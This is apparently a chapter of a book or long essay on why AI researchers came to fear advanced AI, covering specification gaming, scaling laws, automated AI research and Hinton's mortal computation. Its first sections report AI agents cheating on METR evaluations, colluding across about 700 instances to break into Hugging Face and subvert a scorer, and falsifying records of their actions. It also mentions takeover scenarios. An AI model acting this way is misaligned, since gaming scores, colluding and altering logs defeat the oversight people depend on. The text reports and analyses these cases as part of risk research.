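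Krakovna later explained that a long list was useful because people who hear about one failure tend to reply that you can just close the loophole. That reply is less convincing after 50 failures, each with a different loophole that seems obvious only in hindsight. I think she was right, since the variety of cases suggests a common cause.

The list can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody counted the experiments that went well. People are also more likely to submit a failure if it is funny. But the list leaves out failures that nobody noticed, and the robot hand's failure could easily have gone unnoticed.

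Krakovna also distinguished exploiting a badly designed reward, as the boat did, from tampering with how the reward is calculated. Agents had exploited software bugs, but she knew of no real case where one had gained control of its reward channel. She thought this was probably because the agents of the time could take few kinds of action.

### Cheating on tests in 2026

By 2026 agents could write and run software, which gave them many more ways to cheat. In June METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same basic setup. In some tasks, the model extracted hidden information about the tests or the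 expected answers.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It noted that the prompts and task wording can also affect how much a model cheats.

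Yet METR found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected and reported similar incidents itself, which suggested that it would also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thought outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model had improved or had just become better at hiding its misbehaviour.

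### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Ajeya Cotra helped investigate the incident for the non-profits METR and Redwood Research. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) listed five things she had been very wrong about before the attack.

She had expected a few agents acting more or less separately to steal the answers to their tasks. Instead, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, were working together, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the 700 were looking for information about the automated scorer so that they could find better ways to undermine it. This was much closer to the tampering that Krakovna had said was missing from her list. Some agents risked failing their own tasks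 to help the others, and some tried to manipulate the records of what they had done.

Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She had changed her mind about how far things had gone, but she already took the possibility of a takeover seriously. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who called the incident "clear evidence" that nobody knows how to build such systems safely. He runs Apollo Research, an AI safety company, so he was not a sceptic beforehand either. It is much harder to find a researcher who was unconcerned before July 2026 and says the break-in changed their mind.

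Others blamed the incident on ordinary negligence. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said very basic engineering practices could have prevented it completely. She thought talk of autonomous machines was convenient for OpenAI, because it excused the company and made its products look powerful. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise found OpenAI's account of the failure more revealing than the failure itself.

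Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, called the hack more of a systems problem than an alignment problem, and wanted people to write about it in the dry style of an air-crash report. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrowed the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for the accidents that complex, tightly connected systems are bound to have. Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports a more specific criticism from Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, who said OpenAI had relied on an assessment of the model's intent from the start of the test instead of reassessing the risk as the agents gained new abilities.

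Khlaaf and Cotra could both be right about the July incident. Poor engineering may explain how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain why they were trying to fool a scorer. Training that rewards high scores could explain their behavior without any humanlike intent, as it did for the boat. Khlaaf and Cotra disagree more about what comes next. If basic precautions would also contain much more capable agents, the incident mainly shows that OpenAI was careless. Cotra worries that abilities are growing extremely fast, and that agents that learn to falsify their records would undermine the monitoring those precautions depend on.

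## Scaling trends as a reason for concern

The fast growth in AI's abilities that worried Cotra can also worry people who have never seen a system misbehave, because it leads them to expect a dangerous system sooner.

Suppose a researcher in 2015 saw a 5 per cent chance of human-level AI within 20 years, and a 20 per cent chance that people would lose control of it if it came. The chance of losing control within 20 years was then 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 per cent. If ten years of progress raise the first estimate to 50 per cent and the second stays the same, the chance of losing control rises to 10 per cent. The researcher needs no new argument for why AI would be dangerous, and the existing argument can be one that dates back to Turing.

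### The 2020 scaling law

The best-known measurement of this progress comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained networks to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The networks ranged in size from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (another name for weights), and the training data ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

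They scored each model by its loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model with a loss of 3 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among e³, or 20, equally likely tokens. As long as nothing else held the model back, its loss L fell with the computing power C used in training:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so a loss of 3 falls to 2.67, which is like choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens. A thousand times the computing power lowers the loss from 3 to 2.12, or about 8 tokens. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (roughly a million) times as much computing power.

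The regularity of this trend worried some people, although a sceptic can read it as a law of rapidly diminishing returns. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of computing power with no sign of levelling off, and the design of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A company could therefore make progress by buying more computing power, without waiting for the new insight that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had suspected AI would need.

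### Corrections, and the gap between loss and ability

Kaplan and colleagues knew that the law would fail eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They estimated that it would break down at or before a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, though they thought these figures could be out by a factor of ten. Researchers now usually add a floor, as in the textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026):

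L = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and A and α are fitted to the data. If L∞ is 1.7, a fall from 2.0 to 1.9 removes only 5 per cent of the total loss but a third of the loss that can still be removed. The same textbook treats the law as a local fit because the slope differs between settings.

Kaplan and colleagues made a more expensive mistake in 2020 about how to use computing power. They advised anyone with ten times as much of it to make the model about five times larger and train it on only twice as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, beat DeepMind's Gopher, which used about the same computing power but had four times as many parameters and only 300 billion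 tokens of text. Kaplan and colleagues had therefore underestimated how capable a model could be for a given amount of computing power, but following the newer advice also uses up the supply of text sooner.

Neither version of the law predicts what a model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues used the phrase "more is different" to warn that smooth improvement could hide sudden changes in ability, just as the steady growth of an economy does not show which technologies are behind it.

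A task with many steps shows how this can happen. If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it will complete a 20-step task in 12 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step it succeeds in 36 per cent of attempts, and at 99 per cent in 82 per cent. Someone who tests only whole tasks will see a useless system become competent while its accuracy on each step rises gradually. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from this kind of scoring and disappear if the tester gives partial credit. Their argument is a good reason to distrust claims about mysterious leaps, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker has to complete the whole task to succeed.

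### Amodei, Kaplan and Sutskever

Amodei noticed the trend before anyone had published a law for it. When he made speech recognisers larger at Baidu and trained them on more recordings, they kept getting better. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he recalled wondering whether this happened only with speech, until OpenAI's first GPT language model persuaded him that the same approach would work for language. He had earlier told another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, that he got the idea from Sutskever, who said when they met that the models "just want to learn".

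These recollections explain why Amodei came to expect powerful AI soon, but his account of how he came to fear it is less reliable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress in AI drew him to the field in 2014 as a way to speed up medical research, and that he then "quickly came to understand" the risks. He had already questioned Yudkowsky about those risks in October 2013, before he saw the speech results.

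Jared Kaplan is a better candidate for someone who became worried because of the scaling curves themselves. He was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and he has no well-known statement on AI risk from before the scaling paper. A year after it came out he co-founded Anthropic, and in December 2025 he told the Guardian that humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train their own successors. But he could have picked up the concern from other people while he was fitting the curves. Amodei guided the 2020 project from start to finish, and the paper thanks Christiano, Cotra and Olah, among others, for discussions and comments.

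Sutskever was one of the first researchers to pursue large networks. In July 2023 he and Leike started a team at OpenAI to work out how to control superintelligence, which they thought could arrive within the decade. By November 2025 he had changed his mind about scaling. He told Patel that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research, because current models generalise far worse than people do. Willison (2026) still names him among the signatories of a July 2026 letter about the pace of AI, which suggests that his concern did not depend only on scaling trends.

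### Steinhardt's forecasts

Steinhardt too was already concerned by 2015, before the curves became famous. In August 2021, by then a professor at Berkeley, he took the unusual step of paying professional forecasters to predict the best AI results on four tests. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model at the time scored 6.9 per cent. Steinhardt had expected it to stay hard for years. The forecasters expected about 50 per cent by 2025, and he wrote that this was a big surprise to him.

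The forecasters turned out to be too cautious as well:

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes to the images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

On MATH, models reached the score that forecasters had predicted for 2025 three years early. They fell short of the forecast only on adversarial examples, the test most closely related to safety. Four tests over one year are a small sample, and the MATH score came from a single Google model, Minerva, announced at the end of the forecast period. Still, the forecasters had money at stake and no reason to flatter AI companies, so their surprise is better evidence than most.

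In January 2022, before these results came in, Steinhardt began a series of essays called "More Is Different for AI". The title comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, which was also the source of the phrase Kaplan and colleagues had used. One of Steinhardt's examples was uranium, which is just a heavy metal in small amounts but can sustain a chain reaction when enough of it is packed together. He thought AI had started to behave similarly, since large language models could learn a new task from a few examples in their input, though nobody had specifically trained them to do so.

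Steinhardt wrote that engineers approach AI safety by studying current systems and extrapolating, while philosophers, among whom he counted Bostrom, imagine a very capable system and ask what it would do. He tended to think like an engineer himself, but he concluded that most machine learning researchers underrated the philosophers, because anyone who looks only at current systems will miss failures that appear with scale. He also thought the philosophers underrated experiments, whose results often carry over to larger models surprisingly well.

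Progress in machine learning made Steinhardt take more seriously a kind of argument he had first heard from rationalists, so his concern can't be attributed to reading or experience alone.

### What researchers reported in 2026

By 2026 the trend that worried people most was the growing share of AI research done by AI systems. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that gathered more than 1,300 signatures. They wrote that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and saw a real risk that AI's abilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace this work.

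The statement reports what companies believe and gives no measurements, but some of the signatories' comments are more specific. Stephanie Chan wrote that during her ten years in AI she had been surprised every few months by how fast it advanced, no matter how often she updated her predictions. Dawn Song, a computer security expert, pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software.

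It's hard to say how much of this was due to the trend. A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which rattled even Sam Altman, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing didn't require much agreement either. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the statement played down the danger of extinction, though he praised the sentence about losing control.

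*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a count in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. People at all three companies could watch similar progress, so something else must explain the fivefold difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's founders built the company around safety, and it probably attracts people who were worried before they applied.

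Amodei signed the statement and went further in September, when he gave two reasons for wanting to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly, he wrote, because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

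These observations changed Amodei's mind about what to do. A pause had made little sense to him in 2023, because the models were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wanted to distance himself from other people who were worried about AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in January 2026 he criticised "doomerism" for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", while also writing that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi called this criticism a strawman of people more worried than Amodei. Although he disliked their tone, their arguments may still have influenced him, since he had known them for more than a decade.

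Christiano also changed his mind about timing. He had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually, but by September he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

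### The numbers behind the alarm

Pachocki, Hinton, Bengio, Anthropic's Jack Clark and 18 others give more detailed evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). The paper cites Anthropic's report that the share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. In 2023 the best systems could do AI research tasks that take an expert seconds, and by 2026 they could do some that take hours or days.

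Chan and colleagues then ask whether such progress could speed itself up. The answer depends on r, roughly the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when total research doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that a more efficient AI means a proportionally larger workforce. If r is 1.2, doubling total research multiplies the workforce by 2^1.2, or 2.3. The next doubling needs twice as much work, so it takes 2/2.3, or 87 per cent, of the time the last one took, and progress speeds up. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last, and progress slows down.

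Estimates from past data put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be progressing ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues acknowledge many possible obstacles. Experiments need computing power, training runs can take three months or more, and the supply of internet text may be too small to sustain even the current pace after 2028. They also note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and that productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion.

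Under some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Such dates depend heavily on the inputs. One METR estimate puts the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours in June 2026. A three-month project takes about 500 working hours, which is 5.5 doublings longer. If the time horizon doubles every four months, models will reach that length around April 2028. If it doubles every seven months, the average pace METR found for 2019 to 2025, they will reach it in August 2029. Starting from METR's other estimate of 71 hours, which leaves out the attempts where the model cheated, a four-month doubling time gives May 2027.

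Outsiders can't check many of these figures, because the companies measure their own progress and choose what to publish. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Sceptics also suspect the companies of wanting regulation that suits them. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report these figures.

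They cite Good and Turing for the idea that AI could design better AI. They also cite *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex, so they had access to rationalist writing too.

### Researchers who saw the same curves

Amodei's colleagues at Baidu watched the same speech recognisers improve. Andrew Ng, who led the company's AI research, was enthusiastic about large networks, but in 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In December 2017 another Baidu team, led by Joel Hestness, published power laws for speech, translation, language modelling and image recognition. Kaplan and colleagues called this work perhaps the closest to their own. The Baidu team recommended using the curves to debug models, set accuracy targets and plan what computers to build.

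Unlike Ng, Amodei had argued about advanced AI with Yudkowsky and others before he arrived. Ng had also thought about objectives, having introduced inverse reinforcement learning with Russell in 2000, but he saw them as a technical problem. The two men differ in many other ways, so the comparison can only suggest that these earlier conversations affected how Amodei interpreted the results.

Yann LeCun's views make it harder to argue that the evidence is convincing on its own. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and he led AI research at Meta for years. At the end of 2025 he left to start a company that pursues a different approach, and in 2026 he still holds that language models won't reach human-level intelligence.

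Yann LeCun doubts that scaling up language models will lead to human-level intelligence, partly because text carries too little information about the world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, or about 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. Yet he argues that only the child understands how objects move. He wants machines that learn to predict what will happen in the physical world and use those predictions to plan.

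LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate. If a model has a probability e of going irrecoverably wrong at each token, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 0.1 per cent, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost none. This argument has become less convincing, because models that work for hours now write far more than 10,000 tokens. They can do this because they test their work and fix mistakes, so many errors are recoverable. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. Chan and colleagues concede that recent progress has relied on fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer quickly, and that biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback.

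LeCun also disagrees about control. He thinks people want to dominate each other because evolution made them that way, and that a machine will have no such drive unless somebody builds it in. In 2019 he debated this in public with Russell and Bengio. Russell gave the example of a robot that resists being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. LeCun replied that designers would have to be remarkably foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards. He had heard the argument from one of its best advocates, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain his lack of alarm.

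His confidence depends partly on timing. He expects engineers to make AI safe by gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines. That is reasonable if they have decades to do this and the early accidents are small, but much less so if systems start to improve themselves within a few years.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton don't dispute that AI is improving. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argued that its effects will take decades to spread because hospitals, courts and firms adopt new tools slowly. They also argued that a high score on a test doesn't give a system power in the world. Their objection applies best to AI's effects on the wider economy, since an AI company that uses its own models for research doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt them.

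The psychologist Gary Marcus took nearly the opposite position to Ng. He wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, and a year later he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He wanted a pause because he was worried about what unreliable systems and their owners would do, and that worry didn't depend on scaling trends continuing.

If AI completes months-long research projects by 2028, LeCun will have been wrong about how far language models can go. That would not settle his separate claim that a machine won't seek power unless someone builds that desire into it.

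## Hinton's mortal computation and his case that digital intelligence will win

Geoffrey Hinton shared the Turing Award with LeCun but disagrees with him about how capable today's digital machines can become. Hinton thinks they may soon be much more intelligent than people. He arrived at his main argument for this while working on a way to make learning machines use as little power as the brain.

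Since he was at school, Hinton has wanted to know how the brain learns. He told Zhao (2025) in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* that he had "sort of failed at that" and that the neural networks behind today's AI were a side effect of the attempt.

### Hardware whose knowledge dies with it

An ordinary computer keeps its software separate from its hardware, so any two machines of the same type will run a program the same way. To ensure this, engineers drive the transistors hard enough that each one is clearly on or off, which uses a lot of energy. Even simple arithmetic also takes a digital chip many small steps, with roughly 256 (16 × 16) single-bit operations needed to multiply two 16-bit numbers.

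An analog circuit can multiply in one physical step. If the signal is a voltage and the weight is a conductance (how easily a component lets current through), the current is their product. For example, 0.3 volts across 2 microsiemens gives 0.6 microamps. Joining the output wires of several such components adds their currents, so the circuit computes the weighted sum central to a neural network using very little energy.

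No two analog components are quite alike, so a network trained on one chip comes to depend on that chip's quirks, and its weights are of little use on any other. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Hinton's 2022 description of such a computation as mortal because "it dies with the hardware". The knowledge in an ordinary program is immortal by comparison, since someone can load the same weights into a new machine after the old one is destroyed.

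In 2022 Hinton thought mortality might be worth accepting, because mortal computation might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

### The forward-forward algorithm

Mortal hardware needs a new way to learn, because the standard method, backpropagation, requires an exact description of the network. Backpropagation runs an example forward through the layers, measures the error at the end, and works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed. In the simplest network, with one connection after another, the effect of the first weight on the error is

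(error at the output) × (strength of the second connection) × (input signal)

Suppose the designer believes the second connection has a strength of 0.1, but a flaw in the chip makes it −0.05. The calculation has the wrong sign, so training will push the first weight the wrong way. The designer could instead change each weight slightly and see whether the error falls. That works on any hardware, but it takes one trial per weight, so a network with a trillion weights would need a trillion trials for a single round of learning.

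In December 2022 Hinton published "The Forward-Forward Algorithm", which replaces the backward pass with a second forward one. Each layer learns from what it can measure itself:

1. The network receives positive data, meaning a real example. This might be an image of a handwritten 7 with the label "7" coded into a few of its pixels.
2. Each layer calculates its goodness G, the sum of the squares of its units' outputs, and adjusts its own weights to raise G above a threshold θ.
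3. The network then receives negative data, meaning a false example, such as the same image with the label "3". Each layer adjusts its weights to push G below the threshold.
4. In both passes, each layer scales its outputs to a standard overall size before handing them on.

A layer's estimate of the probability that the data is real is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(G − θ)))

If three units have outputs of 2, 1 and 0, then G is 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. With a threshold of 3, p is about 0.88. When the example is real data, each weight changes in proportion to (1 − p) × y × x, where x is the signal arriving along that connection and y is the unit's output. The layer then scales its outputs so that their squares add up to 1, and passes on 0.89, 0.45 and 0. Without this scaling, the next layer could recognise real data from the strength of the signal alone, and would learn nothing of its own.

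None of this requires knowledge of later layers. Hinton pointed out that the network would still learn with a black box between two layers, whereas backpropagation would need a model of the box. To classify a new image, the network tries all ten labels and picks the one with the highest total goodness.

Hinton compared the two methods on two standard sets of images:

| Test | Errors with backpropagation | Errors with forward-forward |
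|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | About 1.4% | 1.36% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), two hidden layers | 37% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 39% | 41% |

These networks were deliberately simple, and ones designed for images do far better on both tests. On the digits, forward-forward matched backpropagation but went through the training data 60 times, compared with about 20 for backpropagation. On the photographs, it did slightly worse. Hinton concluded that forward-forward was unlikely to replace backpropagation where power was not a concern. He ran the experiments on digital computers, so they are evidence that a network can learn without a backward pass, but they did not test whether a trillion analog components that each behave slightly differently could do the same.

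*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) similarly judged that many brain-inspired learning rules suit analog hardware but are not necessarily competitive with backpropagation on digital machines.

### Distillation and weight sharing

If a network's weights are useless on another chip, its knowledge has to be transferred some other way. Hinton proposed using distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network's outputs. The two can run on completely different hardware because the student doesn't use the teacher's weights.

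A teacher's full list of probabilities contains much more information than the right answer alone. Suppose a classifier looks at a photograph of a BMW and scores "car" 10, "garbage truck" 5 and "carrot" 0. It gives each answer a probability in proportion to

e^(score / T)

where T is a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.3 per cent, 0.7 per cent and 0.005 per cent, so the student sees little besides "car". At a temperature of 5 they are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The student can now learn that a BMW is more like a garbage truck than a carrot, which is Hinton's own example.

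In 2015 Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean used this method to train a student on handwritten digits, leaving out every 3. After they corrected the student's tendency to treat 3s as very rare, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, though it had never been trained on one. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's outputs, which indicated how much each 2 or 8 resembled a 3.

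People teach each other in a similar way but convey less information at a time. In a January 2026 lecture at Queen's University in Ontario, Hinton estimated that a sentence contains about 100 bits (summarised in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2026). A student network that learns from a language model can receive 32,000 probabilities for every token, whereas a human student hears only the word.

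"Mortal" may be too strong a term for such hardware. A LessWrong member, the gears to ascension (2023), argued in *Hinton* in February that engineers could scan a trained chip, build an imperfect copy, and correct it by distillation. A commenter doubted that anyone would want mortal hardware, because the ability to copy a model would be worth more than the savings. By May, Hinton was making a very similar comparison in public. He need not have got it from the forum, since its members were discussing one of his talks.

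Digital models have a faster method, called weight sharing. Several copies of one model each read different data and calculate how they would change their weights. If three copies would change a certain weight by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04, all three change it by the average, +0.02. Each copy then benefits from data that only the others have read. This works only because the copies are identical, so each weight does the same job in every copy. Nobody could usefully average two people's brains, because the connections in one don't correspond to the connections in the other.

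In the abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton gave this as the reason chatbots "can learn thousands of times more than any one person".

### How much the copies really exchange

Sharing weights appears to transfer far more information than speech. If a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, one exchange involves 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The linguist Christophe Coupé and his colleagues found in 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits a second on average across 17 languages. At that rate, a person would have to talk for 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 13,000 years, to convey that many bits.

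Hinton gives a lower figure in a podcast quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. He says that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits", or about one bit per connection. That figure would reduce the time needed to convey the same information by speech to about 800 years.

Both figures greatly overstate how much knowledge the copies share. Yujun Lin and colleagues reported in 2017 that 99.9 per cent of what copies exchange in training is redundant, and they compressed it by up to 600 times without losing accuracy. The copies also start with the same weights, so an exchange can't contain more new information than the text they have just read. If 1,000 copies each read 4,000 tokens between exchanges, that text is 4 million tokens long, which a person could read aloud in about 18 days. With 32,000 possible tokens, each token carries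 at most 15 bits, so the total is at most 60 million bits.

Digital copies still have a large advantage, though it's a different one from the 13,000 years. A person who listened for all 18 days would still have to learn from what they heard, while each copy receives the finished changes to its weights. The copies also repeat this exchange many thousands of times during a training run.

Hinton's estimates have varied. In June 2025 he claimed that digital minds are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information", according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* (2025). At Queen's seven months later, he said billions. The larger number follows from his assumptions, since a trillion bits is ten billion times as much as a 100-bit sentence. But that ratio compares raw bits, and nobody has measured the corresponding ratio for knowledge.

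### The argument step by step

Hinton's case that digital minds will surpass ours has three premises:

1. Copies of a digital model can pool what they learn, and people can't.
2. Digital models hold more knowledge in fewer connections.
3. Backpropagation may therefore be a better learning rule than whatever the brain uses.

The first premise is secure, because companies train their models this way. Hinton supported the second with a comparison of sizes. Autoparus' *Хинтон*, a report in Russian, gives his numbers as 100 trillion connections in a human brain and 1 trillion in the largest chatbots of 2023. If such a chatbot holds a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, it stores 100,000 times as much per connection. But that depends heavily on what counts as knowledge. A chatbot can tell you when taxes are due in Slovenia, another of Hinton's examples, but much of a person's brain is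 used for seeing, balancing and tasks like moving furniture around corners.

The third premise is the least certain. A person who lives to 80 has about 2.5 billion seconds of experience, and the brain has about 40,000 connections for each of those seconds. A model with a trillion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens has one weight for every ten tokens. The brain therefore has to learn as much as it can from limited experience, whereas the model has to fit what it learns from far more experience into relatively few weights. Backpropagation may be better than the brain's learning method at the model's task but worse at the brain's.

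Turing in 1951 and Legg in 2008 had already made parts of this argument, and Bostrom listed duplication and shared memory among the advantages of digital minds in *Superintelligence*. Hinton was unusual in having spent years looking for a brain-like learning rule that could compete with backpropagation. His best attempt did slightly worse on small tests. This gave him direct experience that Bostrom lacked, though a gap of a few points on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about how well the human brain learns.

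### Objections about data, power and bodies

The most damaging objection to the third premise is that people learn from far less data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. It also argues that AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill, and that a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem a human student would try once or twice.

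Hinton can reply that pooling makes up for this. If 10,000 copies split 10 trillion tokens between them, each reads a billion, only five childhoods' worth, and every copy gains what the others learned. This is a good reply where text is plentiful or a computer can check the answers. It is much weaker for tasks like running a new company, where there may be only a few dozen relevant cases and no quick way to generate more.

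The brain also runs on about 20 watts. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. Hinton accepts this as part of a trade-off, in which analog hardware is more energy efficient and easier to manufacture but lacks immortality. According to notes in *Frontiers of AI* by an attendee, justunsix, Hinton told an audience in Toronto in June 2025 that digital computation is preferable if the energy is available. Expensive power may slow digital intelligence down or limit how many copies can run, but a company pays for training only once and can then copy the result.

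Hinton partly accepts LeCun's objection that text contains too little information about the physical world. He told Zhao that learning from language alone is inefficient, and that a system that could see and handle objects would learn about space much faster. But he thinks language is enough in principle. For example, a language model trained on long lists of moves in a game will develop something like an internal map of the board, though nobody has shown it one.

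A physicist writing in Korean made a more practical criticism in OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (roughly, "Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"). Hinton often compares digital copies to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. The physicist objects that the chatbots people use don't learn during conversations. They refer back to earlier messages, but their weights stay the same until a new version is trained and released. The physicist adds that two copies may change the same weight in opposite directions, and that different hardware can give slightly different results for the same calculation.

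The point about timing is correct, and Hinton's image gives the wrong impression of current products. But this limit comes partly from how companies choose to run their systems, since they could update the weights more often. The other two points are less serious, because averaging is meant to settle conflicts between copies and training can tolerate small numerical errors.

### Other conclusions from mortal computation

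Researchers have taken up Hinton's term without accepting his conclusion. In *Mortal Computation* (2023), the computer scientist Alexander Ororbia and the neuroscientist Karl Friston argued that human-level AI may need mortal computation. They start from living things, which must keep themselves alive in a changing environment and whose thinking is inseparable from their bodies. On this view, Hinton was on the right track in 2022, and digital models lack something that real intelligence requires. They also see mortal computation's lower energy use as a major advantage given climate change.

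Their argument conflicts with Hinton's only if intelligence depends on having a body to maintain. Digital models can already hold conversations and write software without one, which is evidence against the strong version of this claim. The weaker claim that mortal machines would cope better with a changing physical world while using little power is compatible with nearly everything Hinton says.

*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, by the mathematician Johannes Kleiner, concludes that if consciousness is a computation at all, it must be a mortal one. A chatbot on ordinary digital hardware would then not be conscious. But Hinton said in June 2026, in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, that he believes today's models are already conscious. His warnings don't depend on that belief, because a machine could outwit people even if it felt nothing.

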